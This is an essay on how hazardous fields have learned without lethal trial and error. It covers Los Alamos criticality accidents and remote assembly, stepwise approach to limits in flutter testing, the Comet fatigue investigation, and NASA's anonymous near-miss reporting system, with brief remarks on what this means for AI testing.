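# Building reliable knowledge in fields where some mistakes kill the experimenter

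## Working at a distance and approaching the limit in steps

Most fields learn by trying things and studying what goes wrong. In work with nuclear materials, new aircraft and dangerous chemicals, the worst errors have often killed the people who could have explained them, so engineers and scientists had to find other ways to learn. AI developers may need such methods too, if some failures of advanced AI would be irreversible. Two of the oldest methods are to work at a distance and to approach a dangerous limit in steps.

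### Hand assembly at Los Alamos

Plutonium and enriched uranium give off neutrons, and a neutron that strikes another nucleus can split it and release more neutrons. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. Adding enough material, or surrounding the lump with a reflector that sends neutrons back in, brings it to criticality, the point at which the reaction just sustains itself. In 1945 physicists could not calculate that point well, so at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory in New Mexico, they found it by experiment. They built up each assembly by hand, one piece at a time, and counted neutrons after each addition.

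A second threshold, called prompt criticality, lies a little past criticality. Between the two, the reaction can grow only with the help of the small share of neutrons that emerge seconds late, so it usually grows slowly enough for a person to respond. Past prompt criticality it can grow without them, and in a metal assembly the power can then multiply many times over within a thousandth of a second.

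On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. According to Malenfant in *Criticality Safety*, he was working at night to finish an experiment from earlier in the day, with only a security guard present. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000) report in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* that Daghlian was moving the last brick over the assembly when he noticed from the neutron counters, in time to stop, that adding it would take the assembly past critical. As he drew his hand back, the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. He pushed it off and took the stack apart. He had received an estimated 510 rem, a dose in the range that kills roughly half of untreated people, and died 28 days later. The guard received about 50 rem.

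On 2 October the laboratory ran the assembly again to find out what dose Daghlian had received. The rerun produced about 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, compared with about 10¹⁶ in the accident, and stayed below prompt criticality. The laboratory could re-create the dose this way, but not the sequence of events. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, points out that the guard had not been watching, the trauma made Daghlian's own account unreliable, and his careful dismantling of the stack had removed the physical evidence.

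The second accident involved the same plutonium. On 21 May 1946 a colleague, Alvin Graves, asked Louis Slotin to show him how to make a critical assembly, and Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes". He lowered a beryllium shell over the sphere, resting one of its edges on the tip of a screwdriver. The shell dropped. Raemer Schreiber, working on something else about fifteen feet away, saw a blue flash and felt heat as Slotin flipped the shell off. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. McLaughlin and colleagues give doses ranging from 37 to 360 rem for the seven other people in the room.

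After Daghlian's death, the laboratory forbade anyone to do hazardous experiments alone. The rule did not protect Slotin, and most of the people exposed with him had no part in the demonstration.

Schreiber wrote a memo a week later, which Malenfant reprints, and the two differ over blame. Malenfant, writing in the form of a modern incident report, calls management negligent and the attitude to safety cavalier. Schreiber denied that Slotin had been criminally negligent, arguing that the monitors were running, the observers had agreed by their silence, and Slotin had set wedges to catch the shell. He wanted no attempt to establish legal responsibility. The two men agree much more closely on what went wrong. Nobody had planned the assembly in detail, rehearsed it without the plutonium, or kept a record. Schreiber also thought that new rules alone would not prevent the next accident, since people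 had nominally complied with the old ones. He suggested moving anyone who stopped being nervous about the work to another job.

### A quarter of a mile

The deputy director, Darol Froman, suspended all hand assembly until the laboratory had a building where assembly could be done by remote control. A lecture reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* attributes the long reliance on hand assembly to wartime urgency, but the war had been over for more than eight months when Slotin died. Malenfant, in *Lest We Forget*, dates the first remotely controlled experiment to 13 April 1947. On Schreiber's advice, the crew now included a third person whose only task was to watch for errors.

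The designers had to decide what would stand between the operators and the plutonium. Paxton (1983), in *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site*, describes the options: thick-walled cells with manipulators, or plain distance; robots that copied human dexterity, or conventional machines limited to simple motions. Los Alamos chose distance and simple machines. Operators sat in a control room a quarter of a mile from the assembly. (Oak Ridge and Hanford, the other large wartime nuclear sites, went for shielded cells.)

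Schreiber supported remote control but warned that Slotin had stopped the reaction by hand, and that a machine without an equally quick way to stop it might have let the burst become a real explosion. The new machines therefore had a "scram", which automatically separated the parts. The designers relied on gravity to drive it because gravity would still work in a power failure. Staff also worked at a generous distance. Geer, Koontz and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, judged that this distance, with shielding in some cases, would protect staff against an extreme accident of 10¹⁹ fissions, about three thousand times as many as in the burst that killed Slotin.

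Over the next 35 years, radiation from these experiments killed or disabled nobody, even though Paxton counts eight excursions (runaway bursts) at the site in which the assembly reached or presumably reached prompt criticality.

Remote operation protects experimenters only while they stay away from the assembly. At Sarov, the Soviet weapons laboratory, two men went up to a remotely operated machine on 11 March 1963 to adjust its lift while the plutonium was still in place. They accidentally closed the assembly and received about 370 and 550 rem; both survived. Two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and one at Sarov in 1997 received fatal doses beside assemblies they were building.

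### The eleventh plate

On 18 April 1952 a Los Alamos crew was building a bare cylinder of enriched uranium out of plates 267 millimetres across and 8 millimetres thick. A machine brought the two halves of the cylinder together by remote control, with six plates in the lower half and first three, then four, in the upper half. Two people independently calculated whether the crew could go to eleven plates, and both made the same computational error. The operating rules required a graph of the readings, but nobody had plotted one. McLaughlin and colleagues say that plotting the readings clearly shows eleven plates was too many.

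The crew closed the machine on eleven plates. The assembly produced 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions, about 50% more than the burst that killed Daghlian, before the scram pulled the halves apart. Nobody received any radiation and the uranium was undamaged, but anyone stacking those plates by hand would probably have died.

The accident instead gave the laboratory a measurement. Analysis indicated that the metal had expanded as it heated, which shut the reaction down without intervention. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the accident with stimulating the study of such bursts on Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of enriched uranium, but Paxton writes that the plan already existed and the accident strengthened the case for it. By the middle of 1953 Lady Godiva was producing prompt-critical bursts on purpose. It eventually produced about a thousand, which researchers used to test electronics and to study radiation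 injury in animals. It overran twice. The second time, in 1957, the burst was about twelve times the usual size and put the machine permanently out of use. The operators, again a quarter of a mile away, received no significant dose.

The double error shows that two independent calculations are a weak check if both people can make the same mistake. The graph would have been a different kind of check, because it relies on what the assembly has actually done at each earlier step.

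### Reading the distance to the limit

The graph works as follows. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the assembly leads to in the next generation. Place a steady neutron source inside. For every neutron from the source there will be *k* in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on, so the total per source neutron is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), provided k is less than 1.

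The multiplication, M, is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, and it grows without bound as k approaches 1, which is criticality. Its reciprocal, 1/M = 1 − k, is easier to plot near the limit because it falls to zero there. Estimating 1/M doesn't require knowing the strength of the source. The US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* estimates it by dividing a reference count rate, taken at the start, by the current one. If the count rate has risen fivefold, 1/M is about 0.2.

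Suppose an experimenter adds material and reads 1/M = 0.8 at 2 units, 0.6 at 4 and 0.4 at 6. The readings drop by 0.1 per unit, so a straight line through them reaches zero at 10 units. The experimenter has located the limit while still 4 units short of it.

Real curves may not be straight. If the curve flattens as it falls, a line through the last two points reaches zero too early, and the experimenter stops sooner than necessary. If the curve steepens as it falls, the line reaches zero too late, which is dangerous because the experimenter expects the limit to be farther away than it is. The table compares the straight case with an invented curve, 1/M = 1 − (x/10)² for x units, which also reaches zero at 10. Each forecast uses a straight line through the two latest readings.

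| Units in place | 1/M, straight | Forecast limit | 1/M, bending down | Forecast limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | | 0.96 | |
| 4 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.84 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.64 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.36 | 10.6 |

Every forecast from the bending curve puts the critical point further away than it is, and the early forecasts are far off. A badly placed counter alone can produce this curve. If the counter picks up many neutrons straight from the source, they swamp the few that the assembly adds, and the count rate hardly changes until multiplication is already large. The site's rulebook, *Operating Procedures for the Pajarito Site Critical Assembly Facility* (Malenfant, 1983), therefore tells crews to place counters so that they respond mainly to neutrons born in the assembly.

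The same rulebook forbids any addition that would cut 1/M by more than half. In the straight example, someone at 6 units may go no further than 8. When a machine brings two parts together for the first time, no movement may cover more than half the remaining distance to criticality, and the crew must wait at least 30 seconds after each movement so that the late neutrons can build up.

Halving the remaining distance keeps the experimenter below the limit only if the forecast overstates that distance by less than a factor of two. At 4 units on the bending curve, the forecast limit is 18, so 14 units seem to remain. Adding half of that, 7, brings the total to 11, past the true limit of 10. The other form of the rule allows the same step, because the same straight line predicts that 1/M will fall from 0.84 to 0.42, exactly half. At 6 units, 6.4 seem to remain and 4 actually do, so adding half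 the apparent remainder, 3.2, stays below the limit. The factor of two is a decent safety margin close to the limit but a poor one at the start, before the curve has shown much of its shape. Small early steps are therefore worth the extra time, and the rulebook calls for conservative extrapolation where the meaning of the readings is in doubt.

It also prohibits crews from taking an assembly step with people present unless there is clear evidence that M will stay at or below 10 or that the result is a demonstrated safe configuration. For a compact metal assembly, M = 10 corresponds to about 75 per cent of the critical mass. Malenfant adds that this limit does not guarantee safety by itself, because such an assembly can go past critical if it is dropped into a tub of water, which acts as a reflector.

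The eleventh plate is an example. Whether adding one plate to ten was cautious depended on how many more could be added before reaching the limit, and only the graph would have given that number.

A crew can also follow the procedure and still lose control. At Livermore in California, on 26 March 1963, operators were raising a uranium core in steps into a ring-shaped assembly. Seven steps went well, but after the eighth, which looked like the others, the assembly suddenly went far past critical. About 15 kilograms of uranium burned and another 10 melted. McLaughlin and colleagues think it likely that the core sat very slightly off centre and lifted one or more of the outer rings with it, and that the rings slid down into place after the eighth step. If so, the seven good readings came from an assembly whose parts were not where the operators believed them to be. Heavy shielding kept every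 dose to 0.12 rem or less.

Another accident happened, as Daghlian's had, during the move away from criticality. In February 1951 a Los Alamos crew finished measuring two uranium masses under water and scrammed the machine. The mechanism lifted one mass so fast that the moving water swung it toward the other, and the pair went prompt critical. Later machines had to pass a test for reactivity, the measure of how close an assembly is to criticality or how far beyond it, showing that it fell throughout the separation.

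### Flutter and the flight envelope

Test pilots face a similar limit but cannot work at a distance. Air flowing over a wing or tail can feed energy into its vibrations, which die out below a certain speed but grow above it, often until the structure breaks. Engineers call this growth flutter. According to Kehoe's *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995), the usual test before the mid-1930s was to fly a new aircraft to its maximum speed and see whether it held together.

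In 1935 a German engineer, Von Schlippe, shook an aircraft in flight at its natural frequencies, measured how strongly it responded, and repeated this at progressively higher speeds. The response should climb steeply as flutter approaches, much as M does near criticality. Later engineers worked mainly with damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away, which behaves more like 1/M because it reaches zero where flutter begins. They now fly at a series of steady speeds, excite the structure at each, plot the damping, and extrapolate before they clear the pilot for the next speed. This is called "envelope expansion", the envelope being the range of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft may fly. The process is slow, and the F-14 fighter needed 489 separate excitation runs. *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements* (Kim, 2026) notes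 that it is still the normal route to certification.

The method is weaker in flight flutter testing than at Los Alamos. Kehoe says that engineers cannot accurately extrapolate damping trends to higher speeds, and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Engineers used von Schlippe's technique on several German aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests. The probable causes were poor equipment for shaking the structure and for recording its response. When American engineers tried the approach in the 1940s, one aircraft narrowly escaped destructive flutter.

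Damping measurements can miss approaching flutter partly because an aircraft vibrates in many ways, and damping has to be measured separately for each. If the test does not excite the vibration that will become flutter, the damping plot shows no sign of it. In a 1950s test of a vertical tail, the pilot kicked the rudder to set it vibrating, and no flutter occurred. Small rockets fired on the structure then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots below one the aircraft had already flown with rudder kicks alone. Flying safely at a speed under one kind of disturbance therefore did not show that the speed was safe under another. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* reports another case of flutter at a speed lower than the aircraft had already reached. It also gives one example in which falling decay rates predicted flutter correctly and one in which no valid extrapolation was possible.

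Engineers have responded with margins and better forecasts. Tech Briefs, a magazine of NASA engineering notes, describes a practice of staying 15 per cent away from any speed at which damping trends suggest flutter may be near. To test forecasting methods, NASA built a small wing, mounted it under an F-15 and flew it at rising speeds on five flights in April 2001, NASA Tech Briefs (2003) reports. The wing went into flutter, which revealed the true limit, and Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, compared several methods against it, including damping extrapolation. The arrangement resembles the Los Alamos one in that nobody was sitting in the part meant to cross the limit.

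Some of the crew did move to a safer distance. Early on, the flutter engineer sometimes flew along to do the analysis. In the 1940s the instruments recorded on photographic paper that had to be developed before anyone could read it, so the readings could not always inform the next step. From the 1950s aircraft commonly sent the data to the ground by radio, so the engineer could work there and the measurements survived if the aircraft was lost. Kehoe lists the engineer's removal from the aircraft among the changes that most reduced the hazard.

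### The Comet and the recorder

An airliner in ordinary service has no test engineers watching it, which made it hard to learn from the loss of a de Havilland Comet, the British aircraft that in 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up at altitude near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It carried no flight recorder, and no distress call explained the breakup. The airline grounded its Comets while a committee listed possible causes, with fire high on the list, and engineers made dozens of modifications, none of which addressed the real fault. The Comets went back into service on 23 March, and on 8 April a second one broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

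The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate and gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a state research centre independent of the manufacturer. The investigators had three kinds of evidence. The Royal Navy was raising wreckage off Elba and eventually recovered most of the aircraft. Italian pathologists had examined the bodies and found ruptured lungs, which pointed to a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The investigators also had other Comets to study.

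They put the fuselage of one into a large tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside the cabin to imitate repeated flights. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy. Compressed air would have blown the cabin apart at the first serious crack and destroyed the evidence. The cabin failed after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, 1,221 of them real, with a crack starting at the corner of an opening in the skin. The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the other lost aircraft had made 900. Wreckage recovered from the sea near Elba then showed fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated load, at the corner of an opening in the cabin roof.

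De Havilland had run its own fatigue test, in which a cabin lasted well over ten thousand cycles. But the company had earlier loaded that cabin to about twice its working pressure to prove its strength. The overload had slightly stretched the metal at the most stressed points, making the cabin more resistant to fatigue than those in service. This came to light only when independent investigators tested a second cabin.

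The Comet losses also helped to produce the flight recorder. David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne who had taken part in discussions of the crashes, proposed in 1954 that every airliner carry a device to record the crew's voices and instrument readings. His prototype stored about four hours of both on steel wire. Schreiber had made a similar request in 1946, asking for a wire recorder and a camera to run during every critical assembly. Modern airliners carry a data recorder and a voice recorder in armoured cases with beacons that sound under water, usually toward the tail, where crash damage tends to be lighter.

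Someone with no stake in the answer still has to interpret a recording. International civil aviation rules make preventing further accidents the sole purpose of accident investigation and keep it separate from assigning blame. Schreiber opposed a legal inquiry at Los Alamos for slightly different reasons, but separating investigation from blame and forgoing a legal inquiry both make it easier for survivors, colleagues and manufacturers to disclose what they know.

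### What an approach in steps requires

Approaching a limit in steps first requires a quantity that can be measured far from the limit and that changes as the limit gets closer. 1/M is close to ideal because it follows from the chain reaction itself and has a known value, zero, at the point of danger. Damping is a fair one. Nobody was measuring such a quantity on the Comets, although each pressurised flight was a small step toward failure. Anyone who tests AI models in steps of increasing capability first has to ask whether they have such a quantity.

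The quantity must then change smoothly enough for past readings to help predict the next one. Even the most careful plotting would not have revealed the rings at Livermore. It would also miss an aircraft's loss of stability within a few knots, unless the test points happened to be closer together than that.

Each step must be smaller than the true margin. The experimenter has only an estimate of that margin, so the step must leave room for the estimate to be wrong and for the movement back to go wrong. This is the condition that people under time pressure can most easily drop without noticing, as Slotin did in his two minutes. Distance protects people when this condition or either of the first two fails, but only if the harm weakens before it reaches them. A quarter of a mile was enough for a burst of neutrons because the burst stayed where it was.

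The last requirement is a record made during the work and kept at a safe distance. It does little for the operator. Daghlian lived for four weeks after his accident and could be questioned, but the laboratory still could not establish the order of events. The 1952 crew, by contrast, had their readings in a control room and could go back to them to work out which graph they should have drawn.

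## Near-miss reporting in aviation and other hazardous work

### Two crews on the same approach

On 1 December 1974 Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was flying through cloud toward Dulles Airport, outside Washington. When it was 44 nautical miles away, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain said that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer started down at once. The Boeing 727 struck a mountain in Virginia about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

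An altitude of 1,800 feet was safe only much nearer the runway. The pilots' chart showed the approach twice, from above and from the side. The view from above gave a minimum of 3,400 feet on one of the routes leading to a point called Round Hill, which the aircraft had not yet reached. The side view covered only the last six miles and gave 1,800 feet. During the descent the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum but decided it did not apply to him.

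The NTSB, the US board that investigates air accidents, found that the captain and the controller had misunderstood each other's responsibilities. Pilots had grown used to controllers steering them by radar, and this captain believed no controller would clear him for the approach while high ground was in the way. The controller thought the crew were doing their own navigation and would manage their own altitude.

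Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place. Theirs was a near miss, an event that could well have ended in an accident and did not, partly by chance. The pilots had expected a different kind of approach but got the one to runway 12. They went down to 1,800 feet well before Round Hill and landed without trouble, and realised how low they had been only when they reread the chart on the ground. Because they survived, they could explain that the captain had looked at the chart's side view, seen 1,800 feet, and taken his clearance as permission to descend to it immediately. The investigators of Flight 514 had to work out much the same story from a voice recording.

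United heard about the episode because in January 1974 it had begun inviting its pilots to report safety problems anonymously, and had promised not to punish them. Its staff spoke to the Dulles control tower, which was run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of American aviation. They came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance closer to the airport, and would watch such flights on radar when they had time. They showed the chart to several company pilots, who all read it correctly. United decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

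Showing the chart to colleagues was a poor test, because a pilot who studies a chart on the ground, knowing that somebody has had trouble with it, is likely to find the right altitude. Flight 514's crew went over the chart several times in the air and still got the altitude wrong.

United's notice did not reach TWA's pilots. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that aviation had no generally accepted way to spread such a warning widely and in time. But the FAA had been hearing about the underlying confusion for years. The US Air Force questioned the procedures in 1967, and TWA wrote to the agency on 1 July 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstanding, then cancelled it the following June. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might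 misread the clearance. The NTSB said the evidence did not support that testimony.

Other witnesses said that reports of unsafe conditions often did not reach the FAA or the airlines because people feared punishment. These witnesses asked for a reporting system that would give immunity to anyone who came forward.

### How the reporting system works

The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to it. In August it arranged for the reports to go instead to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA. Its analysts, who include retired controllers and both retired and active pilots, may not work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

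Pilots send most of the reports, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can also file them. Each form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, pick out those that deserve closer study, and may telephone a reporter to clear up a point. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to the reporter, keeping no copy, and remove anything else that could identify the people involved. Once the finished record is in a public database, the staff destroy the original.

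The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the immunity for people who report. The FAA will not ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, or use reports to penalise people. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, had no violation in the previous five years, and sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or events that show the pilot to be unqualified. The stamped strip proves that the report was on time, so a pilot who suspects that someone else noticed a mistake has a selfish reason to report it.

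NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of any other report.

Destroying the originals means that nobody can go back to the reporter later with a better question. The FAA cautions users of the database that the reports describe what people believe they saw, and that nobody investigates or verifies them unless they lead to an alert.

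ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so when a report describes one that still exists, the analysts send an alert, with identifying details removed, to whoever has the authority to act. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that an aircraft flies while it waits its turn. The pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the loop, and the FAA agreed to correct the charts. Pilots and controllers had been working from different information, as they had over Virginia in 1974. ASRS also prints extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which anyone in aviation can read, so lessons can spread beyond the airline where they began.

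In its first years ASRS received about 400 reports a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of that month's reports and controllers sent 266. Since 1976 the system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Railways, hospitals and fire services in the United States have set up similar schemes. Anyone copying the model in another field, including AI, needs an organisation in NASA's role that reporters trust and that cannot punish them.

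### From precursors to an accident rate

Individual reports can reveal a bad chart. Engineers can also use near misses to estimate how often accidents will happen, including accidents that have never happened yet. They treat each near miss as a precursor, an event that forms part of a known path to an accident, and add up the contributions of the different kinds:

accident rate = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃ + …

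Here r is the number of times a year a given kind of precursor occurs, and p is the probability that one such event becomes an accident. A precursor that occurs twice a year and becomes an accident once in 500 times contributes 2 × 1/500 = 0.004 accidents a year, or one every 250 years.

An operator who waited for accidents would learn almost nothing about that risk in a working lifetime. The operator has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing no accidents in ten years, but can expect about 20 precursors in that time, enough for a fair estimate of r.

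Estimating p is harder, because it depends on the safeguards that still stood between the event and disaster. Suppose there were two, and that one fails once in 10 times and the other once in 50. If they fail independently, p is 1/10 × 1/50, or 1 in 500. But if whatever defeats the first safeguard also makes the second fail half the time, p is 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 20, and the accident would happen once every ten years on average. The number of precursors would be the same in both cases, so near-miss counts alone do not reveal this danger, known as common-cause failure. The sum also omits any path to an accident that nobody has thought of, and it comes out too low if people report only some of the precursors.

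An important precursor occurred at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, an entry in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission precursor file, lists the steps. A false signal closed a valve and cut off water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. Cooling water kept escaping, and within six minutes the remaining water was hot enough to boil at the pressure it was under. Yet the water level in the pressuriser, the tank on which the valve sat, rose to its maximum. About 25 minutes later an operator realised that the valve was stuck and closed a second one behind it, ending the leak.

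Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. The editor who introduces Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* writes that the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. There too the steam generators lost their water supply and the relief valve stuck open. The operators saw the high level in the pressuriser, concluded that the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve, and about half of the core melted. The Three Mile Island reactor had far more heat to get rid of than Davis-Besse, because it had been running at nearly full power while Davis-Besse had been at about 9 per cent.

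The operators and the emergency cooling were supposed to be separate safeguards. One misleading indication disabled both, because it led the operators to turn the cooling down. A stuck valve had already produced that indication at Davis-Besse. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors wrote memos urging it to warn the other plants, but the company had not done so by the time of the accident. As with United's notice, people who understood the near miss did not get the lesson to those who needed it.

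Accident records don't always distinguish near misses from accidents in the same way. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, classes Three Mile Island as a near miss, presumably because it injured nobody, but puts its cost at $973 million. Anyone who combines near-miss counts from several sources has to check how each source defined a near miss.

### Reading a harmless outcome

People who know about a near miss may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led, depending on the version, to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed.

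Dillon and Tinsley then had people make risky choices themselves. In one exercise, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated mission and consulted estimates of wheel damage. Those who were also told about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who were not. The researchers found that near misses made the danger feel smaller to participants without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A warning that only repeats the statistics may therefore have little effect on them.

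A lucky escape should provide little reassurance. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of a precursor becoming an accident is equally likely to be 1 in 500 or 1 in 20. After one harmless event, the probability that the lower figure is right should rise only from 50 per cent to about 51. The event also shows that such precursors occur, which may be a reason to raise the estimate of r.

Some near misses make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested groups with different amounts of real expertise on whether to evacuate a home before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, or drill for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In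 *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". In her account, details of the harm that nearly occurred push people toward the second view, and whoever writes up a near miss can include them. United's notice referred to "recent events" and reminded pilots to study their charts. It could have told them that a crew had flown at 1,800 feet toward a mountain of nearly that height.

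Newswise reports that specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters, like members of the public, chose less insurance if they had experienced a near miss, and that some chose none. These decisions were hypothetical, however, and behaviour in real storms may differ. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran followed, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. A false alarm differs slightly from a lucky escape, since people who evacuated had taken precautions and might feel that doing so was sensible. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that near misses affect real decisions as strongly as they affect decisions in experiments.

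Tinsley has since written that near misses precede many, perhaps most, man-made disasters. That is a good reason to study them, but the pattern comes from looking backward from disasters, and near misses that were not followed by a disaster get much less attention. Because of this selection effect, the pattern does not show how often a near miss leads to something worse.

### Minor injuries and major accidents

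In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Later researchers have not been able to check the files he used. Many safety managers took his ratios to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

That follows only if the small and large accidents have the same causes. The precursor formula makes the difficulty plain. Take an invented factory with two kinds of event:

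| Event | Times a year | Chance that one becomes fatal | Fatal accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand injury | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Overfilled chemical tank | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.010 |

If the factory halves its hand injuries, the total number of events falls from 101 to 51 and its safety record looks twice as good, but the rate of fatal accidents falls by less than 5 per cent. Halving the number of overfilled tanks cuts the fatal accident rate by about 45 per cent but barely changes the total number of events.

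BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before the explosion of March 2005, which killed 15 people. The company had taken injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe too. The explosion began when operators overfilled a tower and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack. The same stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous ten years without an explosion. Those releases were the near misses that mattered, but injury rates did not include them.

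Reporting systems for pilots have a milder form of the same problem. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects voluntary reports from business aviation. Departures from the assigned altitude and aircraft coming close to other traffic have made up about 32 per cent of these reports for three years running. ACSF (2026) considers the data good enough to direct attention to where risk is concentrated, but not to measure how much the risk has changed. A common event may deserve less attention than a rare one, depending on how serious the consequences of each could be.

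### Whether reporting prevents accidents

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but the reporting system was only one of several changes that followed Flight 514. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* lists the others. The agency required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is approaching too fast. It told controllers to give altitude limits on approaches like the one to runway 12, and it modified their radar to alert them when an aircraft strayed from its altitude. Chart makers changed their format. Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground fell from one in 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million, and the FAA credits much of the drop to the warning system and its successor. Reports may also have helped, but this record is not enough to separate their effect from that of the other changes.

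The system's own staff have grown more careful about what they claim for it. In 1996 they wrote in their newsletter that it had saved lives "without any doubt", but in the 2026 anniversary issue they concede that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

The number of reports doesn't show how often things go wrong, because it also depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Controllers sent about 1 per cent of ASRS reports before 2010, and about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011. The Flight Safety Foundation traces the jump to a new programme for controllers, which began passing copies of its reports to NASA in November 2009. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, the annual total fell from 107,879 to 65,656, and by 2023 it was back at 106,087. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that the system's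 director, Becky Hooey, takes the recent growth to mean that people in aviation are actively working on safety. She may be right, but a rise in dangerous events would also increase the total.

Researchers could instead compare airlines' accident records before and after they set up internal reporting schemes. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) encourages such schemes as a way to find precursors to accidents. Accidents are now too rare for this comparison to work well at any single airline. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) gives a worldwide rate of one accident in every 760,000 flights in 2025, compared with one in 268,703 in 2005. At the 2025 rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect between two and three accidents in a decade. If a reporting scheme halved its risk, it would expect one or two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Researchers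 can pool data from many airlines, but those that adopt reporting early may well have been improving already.

Even the assumption that airlines with more incidents go on to have more accidents has had little statistical support in American domestic aviation. The best evidence for reporting is therefore the cases that can be traced from one person's report of a hazard to its removal by someone else, such as the holding pattern on two charts. These cases show that the system finds real faults, but not how many of those faults would have killed anyone.

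Searle's title refers to a related difficulty. Much of the improvement in aviation once came from accident reports. As accidents become rarer, the industry has fewer reports to learn from and depends more on near misses, which are weaker evidence.

### Blame and concealment

At Los Alamos, the staff who ran critical experiments from a quarter of a mile away circulated accounts of their accidental bursts so that others would not repeat them. In a foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Hugh Paxton recalls that the person at the controls during the first of these bursts exclaimed "a disaster!", though it had no consequences. Being open was fairly easy when a mistake had hurt nobody, but it is harder where the main protection is the workers' own conduct, as in the plants that processed plutonium and uranium, because reporting a problem there usually means reporting what somebody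 did wrong.

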